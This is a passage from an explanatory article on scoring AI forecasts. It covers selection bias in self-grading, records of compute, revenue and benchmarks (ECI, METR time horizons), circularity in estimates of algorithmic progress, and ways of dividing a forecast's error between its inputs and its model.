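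Forecasters who grade themselves also choose how to combine the results. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) scores 15 numerical predictions, seven of them about compute. Averaging all 15 equally puts real progress at 75% of the scenario's pace, but averaging by category gives about 65%. Lifland and Kokotajlo chose the category average and reported both figures, though a less scrupulous forecaster could have published only the higher one.

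Revisions can make a forecast harder to score, even when made honestly. The AI Futures Project published a graph of time horizons alongside *AI 2027* and later found an error in it. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculate that real progress ran at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve but 1.04 times the pace of a typical curve from the underlying model. Depending on the version, the forecast was either far too fast or almost exactly right. A scorer should grade the published curve, since readers relied on it, and report the corrected one separately as a test of the model.

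Another bias comes from scoring too early. Murphy and colleagues' median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of these problems that its models had found, so the question can be settled years before its deadline. If AI had kept failing, the question would have stayed open until 2040. Questions like this are settled early only when progress is fast, so scoring just the settled ones makes forecasters look too cautious. Todd's October 2026 tally includes several forecasts for the end of that year that AI had already exceeded, while forecasts that might prove too high could not yet be scored. The misses he found are real, but an unbiased count should either wait for each deadline or include the open questions.

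### Remedies

The first safeguard is an archived copy made as soon as possible after publication. Todd links to a saved version of his March 2025 article, but that copy dates from February 2026, so it is weaker evidence of what he originally published than a copy from the first week would be. For a model, the archive should include the code and parameter values as well as the text.

The second is a complete sampling frame, a list of every forecast that fits the rule, drawn up before scoring. A scorer could take every question in a tournament or every dated number in a scenario, and record what was dropped and why. AI Impacts did something similar by keeping its deleted entries on a separate sheet. A frame of public statements will still over-represent people who like making them, so its results apply to public statements and not to expert opinion in general.

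Outside graders also help, though independence is a matter of degree. Gavin Schmidt helped to score Hansen's 1988 projections while working at the NASA institute that produced them. The fixed rule and the public data and code protect that study from bias more than its authors' independence does. The scorer of *Situational Awareness* had no part in the essay and listed in advance what would change each verdict. For example, the verdict on freely available models returns to "open" if those models fall more than about 18 months behind for two generations running. Armstrong and Sotala recommend hiding the names of non-expert forecasters from whoever assesses their predictions, which would make sense for famous forecasters too.

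Some forecasters now use AI to grade their predictions. In *AI predictions 2025 report card*, the blogger dantaylorwatt asked three AI assistants to grade his, having done the grading himself the year before. He told them the predictions were his and asked for a grade without defining the criteria. ChatGPT gave 8 out of 10 to a prediction that Google would "consolidate its newfound lead" in AI video, while noting that the gap had narrowed. An outside grader, human or machine, needs a definition of success that the forecaster wrote down before the result was known.

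## Establishing what actually happened

Hausfather and colleagues could take observed temperatures from five published records. Nobody keeps comparable records for AI, so a scorer has to assemble them, often from outsiders' estimates of figures that companies keep secret. The choice of record matters, because for Hansen's Scenario B, different estimates of past forcing gave quite different errors for the same model.

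### Spending, chips and training compute

Epoch AI regularly estimates the main inputs to AI progress. The table gives its latest figures, mostly from its *Trends in AI* dashboard, which it updated in November 2026.

| Input | Yearly growth | Uncertainty | What companies keep secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on compute | Anthropic 4×, OpenAI 3× | About 20% either way on Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 totals | Contracts, and the split between training and other uses |
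| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× since 2023 | Nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled | Discounts for large buyers |
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× since 2020 | 4× to 6× (90% interval) | Compute used in the newest runs |
| Algorithmic progress | 3× (December 2025) | 1.8× to 5.3× in an earlier estimate | Unpublished methods and experiments |

The spending figures rely heavily on press reports. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the AI company Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Spending and chip prices together provide a rough check on the growth in training compute. The dashboard shows training costs growing by a factor of 3.5 a year, and 3.5 × 1.49 is 5.2, close to the fivefold growth in the table. This is only weak confirmation, because the periods differ and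 one institute made all three estimates.

Secrecy is most damaging for the largest training runs. In July 2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI was still the one for xAI's Grok 4, a year-old model trained with about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached about 2.5×10²⁷ FLOP by then. Either some company had trained a much larger model without disclosing the compute, or growth had slowed, and there isn't enough public information to tell which.

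Researchers can estimate a company's whole stock of chips more easily than a single run. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates OpenAI's stock from the power it uses. OpenAI disclosed that its computing capacity drew 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI adjusts these figures for rounding and for a 10% chance that they include cooling and other overheads. It then assumes that OpenAI's new chips match the mix Nvidia was selling shortly before, and divides the power by the amount each type of chip and its server use. This gives the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s (an Nvidia chip that serves as the unit) at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

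Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's compute from its reported cloud bills and the rental price of chips. The power and spending methods give similar figures for the end of 2025, 1.74 million and 1.64 million, but differ more for the end of 2024, at 384,000 and 506,000. OpenAI's compute therefore grew 4.5-fold in 2025 by the power method and 3.2-fold by the spending method.

The evidence on Anthropic conflicts more sharply. In a leaked memo to investors, OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of its own, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added capacity late in the year, used cheaper chips or counted costs differently. It also gives the memo's estimate a wide margin of error because OpenAI was describing a rival.

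A scorer also has to measure the same quantity that was forecast. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so total chip sales are a poor measure of the compute these companies had. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments, rather than for final training runs or serving users. The best model also doesn't always come from the largest training run. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

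Even researchers with inside access can't always publish what they learn. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the study suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at the company. An outside scorer who quotes that figure has no way to reproduce it.

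### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly. They infer it by comparing how much compute models from different years needed to perform equally well. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, sets out the method that Anson Ho and colleagues used in 2024 for language models. It starts from this equation:

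L = E + A / (N × q_N)^α + B / (D × q_D)^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the amount of training data. The two q terms describe how efficiently the model uses its parameters and data. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimate.

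The estimation then takes four steps:

1. Collect the date, size, training data and loss of many published models.
2. Assume that both q terms grow at a steady yearly rate, the same for every developer.
3. Fit the equation, which separates the fall in loss that comes with more parameters and data from the fall that comes with a later date.
4. Divide the effect of a year by the effect of data (or of parameters). The result is the rate at which better algorithms replace data (or parameters).

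In an invented example, ten times as much data lowers the loss by the same amount as two years of algorithmic progress with the data unchanged. One year of progress is then equivalent to multiplying the data by about 3.2, the square root of ten.

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* gave the pace of algorithmic progress as equivalent to doubling compute every 5 to 14 months, or growth of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. Over five years, the low rate multiplies effective compute by about 20 and the high rate by about 4,100. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the rate at 3 times a year. Its November 2026 dashboard gives no rate for algorithmic progress.

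### Selection bias

The second step is hard to believe if taken literally, as Whitfill points out, because it means that every developer in a given year has equally good algorithms. Allowing for differences between developers, and simplifying the equation to data alone, gives:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year × (Y − Y₀) − β × ε

Y is the year of the model and Y₀ a reference year. The rate of algorithmic progress is β_year / β. The new term, ε, is how much better a developer's algorithms are than the trend for that year. Ho and colleagues had no data on ε, so their fit leaves it out. This omission is a problem because ε is related to how much data developers use. They choose their data and compute after seeing how well their algorithms work in small experiments.

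If the developers with the best algorithms also train on the most data, the fit attributes gains from better algorithms to data. It then overestimates β and underestimates algorithmic progress. The bias can also run the other way. A company with much better algorithms may already be ahead of its rivals and see no need for more data, in which case the fit underestimates the value of data and overestimates algorithmic progress.

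Whitfill tested the size of the effect with a simulation that combined the real dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' collection with simulated losses, setting true progress at 45% a year. The method estimated 16.5% a year when ε and the logarithm of dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. At more extreme correlations, the estimates were off by as much as a factor of four. Whitfill warns against relying on the exact figures, because they depend on how much the simulated developers differ from one another.

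Some evidence suggests that real estimates of progress are too high. In experiments that vary the data but keep the algorithms fixed, β is about 0.37, and selection can't affect that number. Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. Because the estimates divide by β, they could overstate progress about ninefold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data. The ninefold figure is therefore more useful as a reason to run more experiments than as a correction to forecasts. Experimenters could settle more of the question by assigning compute or algorithms at random.

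A single yearly rate may also be the wrong thing to look for. Many improvements help large training runs more than small ones (Davidson, 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). In Davidson's invented example, a design that activates only part of a model at a time saves about 10% in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. Two researchers could study the same invention at different scales and correctly report different rates of progress.

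### Circularity

Using algorithmic progress as an input to scoring creates a logical problem as well as a statistical one. Researchers calculate algorithmic progress as the improvement in performance that compute doesn't explain, so if a scorer uses it to explain that same performance, the explanation will always fit.

Suppose experiments with fixed algorithms show a capability index rising 10 points for each order of magnitude of compute. Over some later period, compute grows by one order of magnitude and the index rises 20 points. Compute accounts for 10 of those points, so a researcher attributes the other 10 to algorithms and records one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. Effective compute has then grown by two orders of magnitude, and the response is 20 / 2, or 10 points per order of magnitude. If the index had risen 30 points, the researcher would have recorded two orders of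 magnitude of algorithmic progress, and the response would have been 30 / 3, again 10. No result could have shown that a forecaster was wrong to assume a response of 10.

A scorer can avoid this by estimating algorithmic progress from one kind of performance, such as loss on text, and testing the response on another, such as success at long software tasks. The two are not fully independent, because the same inventions improve both. A scorer can also treat training compute as the only input and count better algorithms as part of the response. This is a real test, but of a broader claim about how fast AI improves as compute grows.

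Aerosols, the main uncertainty in past forcing, cause a milder version of this problem in climate science. Scientists can estimate their effect from emissions and from how the particles scatter sunlight, without using the temperature record. Only estimates inferred from observed warming are circular. The uncertainty is also smaller, since estimates of the excess forcing in Scenario B ranged from about 5% to 30%, whereas the estimates of algorithmic progress differ by a factor of three in a single year.

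### Benchmarks and their ceilings

Someone has to run a benchmark before its score can be recorded, and results can arrive late. In the AI Digest survey, people predicted the top score at the end of 2025 on OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document. The median forecast was 60%. Epoch AI first reported the result as 66.3%, then corrected it to 72.6%. The correction doubled the forecast's error from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points. It also lowered the forecast's skill from 0.85 to 0.74, measured against a baseline of no change from the starting score of 24.5%.

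The survey's result for RE-Bench has a different weakness. The benchmark has seven open-ended machine learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a standard set by human experts gets 1. The median forecast was 1.1, close to the recorded result of 1.13. But that result came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher.

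The missing problems matter because some allow much higher scores than others. The theoretical maximum ranges from 1.25 on one problem to 2.53 on another and averages 1.82. For a set of five, the average maximum ranges from 1.54 to 2.03, depending on which two are missing. Some forecasters predicted scores above 1.82, which nobody could have achieved on the full benchmark.

The highest achievable score on a benchmark can also be below 100%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, Epoch AI cites analyses suggesting that 5 to 10% of the questions are faulty, so the practical maximum is probably 90 to 95%. Once scores are near the maximum, even a badly overoptimistic forecast can miss by only a few points. Epoch AI says benchmarks tend to reach this point within one to three years, which is before many forecasts come due.

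### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks so that researchers can compare models that never took the same tests. Epoch AI borrows the method from educational testing, where students sit exams of different difficulty. It estimates each model's capability C, each benchmark's difficulty D and a slope α, using the equation:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

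A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of about 145, but their slopes differ. As a model's ECI goes from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same gain in capability therefore looks more than twice as large on ARC-AGI as on WeirdML.

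*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, emphasises that the method uses only benchmark scores, with no information about dates or compute. A scorer can therefore compare ECI with training compute without having assumed any link between them. The paper also shows how to calculate a rate of algorithmic progress from the index, but the comparison becomes circular again if the scorer adds that rate.

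In November 2026, Epoch AI changed how it estimates the index (Emilia Álvarez and Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The new method produces a range of plausible values for each model and the probability that one model is more capable than another. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. For models stronger than GPT-4, the new method moved scores by only about one point on average.

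Small changes in a model's score can still affect the verdict on a forecast. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in September and 169 in November. The highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, so three points are worth about two and a half months of progress. In November the highest score was 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The Manifold prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* divides most of the possible answers into five-point bands, with a boundary at 175. Its rules call for the latest official scores if Epoch AI changes its method, and allow an adjustment or an ambiguous result if the scores no longer mean the same thing.

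Perfect scores are also difficult to handle because no finite capability gives an expected score of exactly 100%. Epoch AI treats them as 99.9%, but a perfect result also fits 99.99%, which would imply considerably more capability on the curve. Tim H (2026) found in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the index.

Epoch AI sets the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and measures everything else relative to them. The index also reflects the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain. When Epoch AI looked for faster progress since reasoning models appeared, it found this in three of its four measures, which covered mostly programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. In November 2026 it tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee, including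 the two with the highest ECI.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is measured in human time, a more natural unit than ECI's. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task, most of which involve software, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

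*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55%, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR (2026) reported that the doubling time for models since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. The horizon therefore grew by a factor of either 4.6 or 6.9 a year, depending on the task set, so a forecast of sixfold annual growth would be too high by the old set and too low by the new one.

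The human times are also uncertain. METR had measured them for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included this uncertainty in the calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in human times as large as the differences between people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. So METR's data are better for scoring a forecast of how fast horizons will grow than a forecast that AI will reach a particular horizon by a particular date.

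By early 2026, the test was almost too easy to measure the best models. Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of four months, that interval covers more than a year of progress. In May, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

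METR has since added harder tasks. In their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, the new tasks would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially. METR also tested work that requires judgment. Its staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A short doubling time on checkable tasks therefore can't by itself confirm a forecast about research as a whole.

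The length of task an AI can do also depends on the success rate required. The 2025 paper found that horizons at 80% success were about five times shorter than at 50%. If horizons double every seven months, models reach a given horizon about 16 months later at 80% than at 50%. A forecast that AI will do "day-long tasks" is too vague to score closely unless it gives a success rate.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from ECI scores were 33 times those recorded at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. METR acknowledges that real jobs are messier than its tasks, because they require more background knowledge and a program can't check whether they succeeded. The comparison also relies on extrapolated horizons, so it doesn't show that METR mismeasured its own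 tasks, but it does show how much the choice of outcome can matter. By contrast, the mismatch between air and sea temperatures in the climate study affected trends by only about 7%.

### Revenue

Revenue has no ceiling, and companies have to count it anyway, but they do so in different ways. Until 2026, OpenAI recorded only its 20% share of Microsoft's sales of access to OpenAI's models. Anthropic records all of its cloud partners' sales of its models and treats the partners' share as a cost. In 2025, those sales made up roughly $1 billion of its $4.5 billion in revenue. If Anthropic had recorded only 20% of them, its total would have been about $3.7 billion, even though customers paid the same amount.

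The starting figure can be wrong as well. The AI Digest survey gave forecasters a combined annualised revenue of $4.7 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but the OpenAI part dated from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached about $6.4 billion. Someone who expected revenue to triple in 2025 would have predicted $14.1 billion from the survey's figure and $19.2 billion from the later one. Actual revenue was $30.4 billion, so both predictions were much too low, but part of the error in the first came from the survey's outdated starting figure.

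### Scoring against several records

Since no single record is reliable enough, a scorer should use several:

1. Write down the quantity the forecaster predicted, including the date, the unit and any success rate. Note every mismatch with the available data.
2. Collect at least two records of each input and outcome, preferably from different evidence, such as power use and spending for a company's compute. Two figures that rest on the same leak count as one record.
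3. Save a dated copy of each record, along with the figures available when the forecaster wrote.
4. Score the forecast against every record. If the score depends on both inputs and outcomes, use every plausible combination, as the climate study did.
5. Report the middle score and the full spread, and say which record produces each extreme.

Suppose someone had predicted that OpenAI's compute would quadruple in 2025. The prediction would have been 12% too low by the power method and 23% too high by the spending method. A fair report would give both figures and say that the prediction was about right but the direction of its error is unknown. Any verdict of "consistent with the evidence" also needs to include the spread between the estimates, because poor records make it easier for a prediction to receive that verdict.

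Scores need updating when the records change. By July 2026, new data had raised Lifland and Kokotajlo's main pace estimate for *AI 2027* from about 65% to a preliminary 75%, although the predictions had not changed.

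## Dividing an error between inputs and model

A scorer who has records of the inputs and the outcome can work out how much of a forecast's error came from the inputs and how much from the model. *The Accuracy of Past Projections of U.S. Energy Consumption* (O'Neill and Desai, 2003), a close precedent, examined two decades of projections by the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). Energy use equals economic output (GDP) multiplied by energy intensity, the energy used per dollar of output, so GDP acts as the input and intensity as the response. Projections for 10 to 13 years ahead missed energy use by only about 4% on average. But projections for ten or more years ahead put GDP more than 15% too high and energy intensity more than 15% too low, and the two errors mostly cancelled.

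A forecast of AI capability has the same form. The expected gain is the growth in inputs multiplied by the response.

### Measuring the response

The AI counterpart of implied TCR is the capability gained per order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute:

response = gain in capability / OOMs of effective compute added

Orders of magnitude (OOMs) are a sensible unit for compute because capability seems to rise by about the same amount with each tenfold increase, just as each doubling of carbon dioxide adds about the same forcing. Capability also needs a scale on which equal steps mean the same thing. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a 10-point gain on the index (ECI) should in theory be as impressive from 100 to 110 as from 140 to 150. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

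*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* expresses the relationship as:

C = k × ln F + b

C is capability, F is training compute, k is the response, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, the researchers compared models of different sizes that a developer had trained with the same algorithms and data. They had enough data for only three families, all versions of Meta's Llama, and got values of 0.12, 0.18 and 0.20, so the strongest response was about 1.7 times the weakest. This uncertainty also affects the inputs, because the estimate of algorithmic progress is 4 times a year if k is 0.20 and 20 times a year if k is 0.12. The researchers trusted the 0.12 value least but had no strong reason to exclude it.

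*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses Epoch AI's work to estimate that capability rises by about 6.5 ECI points each time effective compute grows by a factor of 2.718, or 15 points for each tenfold increase. This estimate assumes that a tenfold increase in effective compute from algorithmic progress adds as much capability as a tenfold increase in training compute.

A scorer can instead use training compute alone as the input, which changes what counts as model error. Underestimating algorithmic progress is an input error if the input is effective compute, but a model error if it is training compute alone, because better algorithms then appear as more capability per unit of compute. Effective compute is more informative, provided that the estimate of algorithmic progress isn't circular.

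Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give another reason to consider physical compute alone. In their model, companies find better algorithms by running experiments, so algorithmic progress depends on compute too. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, then:

growth in time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth in compute

Growth here means growth in the logarithm. The time horizon's response to effective compute is γ, and λ/β is the growth in algorithmic efficiency for each unit of growth in experimental compute. The response to physical compute is therefore larger than γ, because extra compute also leads to better algorithms. If compute growth halves, growth in the time horizon also halves.

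Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. After they allowed for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon, though the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. At OpenAI, research compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025, so ten times the compute went with roughly ten times the horizon. The model assumes that compute, not labour, limits research. It would fail if AI systems took over enough of the research to speed it up by themselves, and METR's October 2026 study of Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up research there.

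### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster expects effective compute to grow by 2 OOMs in four years and each OOM to add 10 points of capability, for a gain of 20 points. Effective compute actually grows by 4 OOMs and each OOM adds 7 points, for a gain of 28 points.

The forecast was 8 points too low because it implied a gain of 5 points a year and the real rate was 7. But it also implied 10 points per order of magnitude of compute when the real figure was 7, so the model overstated the effect of compute. Someone who saw only the yearly rates might raise the model's response to compute, which would make the model worse.

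To divide the 8 points, the scorer corrects one assumption at a time. With the right inputs, the model would have projected 4 × 10, or 40 points. The input error is then 20 − 40, or −20, and the model error is 40 − 28, or +12. If the scorer corrects the response first instead, the projection is 2 × 7, or 14 points. The model error is then 20 − 14, or +6, and the input error is 14 − 28, or −14.

| Method | Input error | Model error | Total |
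|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the inputs first | −20 | +12 | −8 |
| Correct the response first | −14 | +6 | −8 |
| Average of both orders | −17 | +9 | −8 |

The order of correction matters because the errors multiply. The forecaster was off by 2 OOMs and by 3 points per OOM, so 6 points of the error depend on both mistakes. The scorer attributes all 6 to whichever assumption they correct first.

Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, recommend averaging over all possible orders. The method comes from game theory, where Shapley proposed it for dividing what a group of players earns together. It is the only method that meets four conditions:

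- The parts add up to the whole.
- The order makes no difference.
- A factor that never changes the result gets zero.
- The parts of a combined outcome are the sums of the parts of its components, and they scale with the outcome.

Two assumptions simplify the calculation. The input error is the error in OOMs multiplied by the average of the two responses: −2 × 8.5 = −17. The model error is the error in the response multiplied by the average of the two OOM figures: +3 × 3 = +9.

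The average is a fair way to divide the error, but no run of the model produces it. The +12 is more useful to someone who plans to use the model again with better inputs, because it is how far the model would have overshot with perfect inputs. A scorer can report both the average and the +12.

For Hansen's Scenario B, a logarithmic scale attributes about 55% of the excess warming to inputs and 45% to the response. The Shapley average gives the same split. Correcting the inputs first would give 61% and 39%, and correcting the response first 50% each. Both methods avoid this dependence on order, but logarithms work only when the forecast is a simple product and all the quantities are positive. They also give awkward results when errors offset each other. In the AI example, the inputs would account for about 206% of the miss and the model for −106%.

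Switching from effective to physical compute can reverse the sign of the model error. Suppose that the forecaster's 2 OOMs consisted of one from training compute and one from better algorithms, and that the real 4 OOMs consisted of one and three. Measured against training compute alone, the projected response was 20 points per OOM and the real one was 28. The input error is zero because the forecaster got training compute right, and the model error is −8. The model now looks too pessimistic, though it looked too optimistic when measured against effective compute. With effective compute, the scorer can explain the difference by splitting the error into zero for training compute, −17 for algorithmic progress and +9 for the response. Audoly and colleagues point out that the number of cases to calculate doubles with each added factor, so a scorer of a complicated model should group its assumptions.

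The split also depends heavily on the records. If effective compute could have grown by anywhere from 3 to 5 OOMs, the averaged model error ranges from +1.7 to +15.4, although the total error stays at −8. A range this wide is realistic, because estimates of algorithmic progress run from 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, a difference of almost 2 OOMs over four years.

Inputs and response may also influence each other. O'Neill and Desai acknowledge that assumptions about the economy affect projections of energy intensity, so the two errors they measure are not fully independent. In AI, more capable models bring in revenue, which pays for more compute. A forecaster who underestimates the response may therefore underestimate later inputs too, and this will appear as a separate input error even though it follows from the first mistake.

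### Choosing a baseline

Against a baseline of no change, the example forecast has a skill of 0.71 (1 − 8/28) on capability over time and 0.57 (1 − 3/7) on capability per OOM. But a positive score is weak evidence of a good forecast, because this baseline is easy to beat when capability rises every year.

Suckling and Thompson (2014), in *Evaluating model performance*, compared climate models with a simple statistical rule on hindcasts of up to ten years. The rule starts from the latest observed temperature and adds changes seen in the past record. It had about as much skill as the climate models, and both did better than a fixed average of past temperatures. A scorer who compared the climate models only with the fixed average would have missed that they were no better than the rule.

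For AI, the natural equivalent is a continued trend. Suppose capability had been rising by 6 points a year at the time of the forecast. Extending that trend gives 24 points over four years, which is wrong by 4. The forecast was wrong by 8, so its skill is 1 − 8/4, or −1. It scored well against a no-change baseline but did worse than the extended trend. The response needs its own baseline. If each OOM had been adding 8 points beforehand, assuming the same rate would have missed by only 1 point per OOM, and the forecaster's skill on the response would be −2.

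This baseline is also fairer, because the forecaster could have used it at the time. The scorer must therefore fit the trend only to data available on the publication date. The choice of period matters a lot. Epoch AI finds that the top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. Judging a forecast from early 2024 against the faster trend would be unfair. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* reports that time horizons now grow about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Over two years, the faster rate multiplies the horizon by about 100 and the slower one by about 9.

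Extrapolated trends have sometimes been too low. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extrapolated from September 2024 and slightly underestimated the following year, though its researchers deliberately chose that date as the worst case, just as reasoning models appeared. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2's ECI of 174 was above the trend that reasoning models had set before GPT-6 Astra, according to Bogaart and colleagues. A forecaster who predicted these accelerations deserves credit, and scoring against a continued trend gives it. Scoring against a no-change baseline barely distinguishes that forecaster from one who only expected some progress.

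When the trend is almost exactly right, the scorer divides by the trend's error, which is near zero, and even a good forecast gets a terrible score. If the trend had missed by half a point, the example forecast's skill would be −15. The scorer should therefore report the errors in points next to the skill score.

### Forecasts of a date

Many forecasters predict when AI will reach some capability. If effective compute grows by g OOMs a year, then after t years it equals the current amount multiplied by 10 to the power of g × t. Setting this equal to the compute the capability requires, and solving for t, gives:

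years to threshold = (log₁₀ of required compute − log₁₀ of current compute) / g

In mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI had used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. If a capability requires 10³⁰ FLOP with today's algorithms, the gap is a factor of about 2,000, or 3.3 orders of magnitude (OOMs). *From AGI to ASI* (2026) conservatively estimates that effective compute grows by about 1 OOM a year, so the wait would be 3.3 years. At 0.7 OOMs a year, the growth rate of training compute alone, it would be 4.7 years.

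An error in each term moves the date differently:

- **Required compute** depends on the model. An estimate that is 1 OOM too high makes the date 1/g years too late. That is one year if compute grows by 1 OOM a year, and two years if it grows half as fast.
- **Current compute** depends on the records. If a company has secretly trained a model with 2.5×10²⁷ FLOP, the gap is only 2.6 OOMs and the threshold is 0.7 years closer.
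- **Yearly growth** is an input. Halving it doubles the wait, from 3.3 years to 6.6. The same mistake does more damage when the threshold is further away, since a gap of 10 OOMs would take 20 years instead of 10.

Overestimating growth also causes a larger error in the date than underestimating it by the same amount. In this example, the date is 1.4 years later if growth is 0.3 OOMs a year slower than expected, but only 0.8 years earlier if growth is 0.3 faster. So a forecaster who is equally unsure about growth in both directions should allow more room for late dates than for early ones.

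The worked example can also be a forecast of when capability will rise by 20 points. The forecaster thought this would take 2 OOMs at half an OOM a year, and so predicted four years. It actually took 20/7 (about 2.9) OOMs at 1 OOM a year, and so happened after 2.9 years. The forecast was about 14 months too late. With the right growth rate, the model would have given two years, about 10 months too early. Averaged over the two orders of correcting the inputs and the model, the input error made the date 2.4 years too late and the model error made it 1.3 years too early. The scorer needs a continued trend as the baseline, because AI would never reach the threshold under a no-change baseline.

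If growth changes over time, the scorer adds up each year's growth until the total fills the gap. Whitfill and colleagues did this with OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In that projection, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. A forecaster who missed the slowdown could therefore be almost right about an early milestone and very wrong about a later one, even though both forecasts used the same model and made the same mistake about inputs.

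### When the division breaks down

The method needs a fairly steady response over the period, but AI's response to physical compute has changed sharply. Training compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. Dividing Epoch AI's ECI trends by that growth gives about 20 points per OOM since reasoning models arrived, and about 9 for models that don't reason. A single average for a forecast that spans both periods wouldn't describe either one, so the scorer should calculate the response separately for each.

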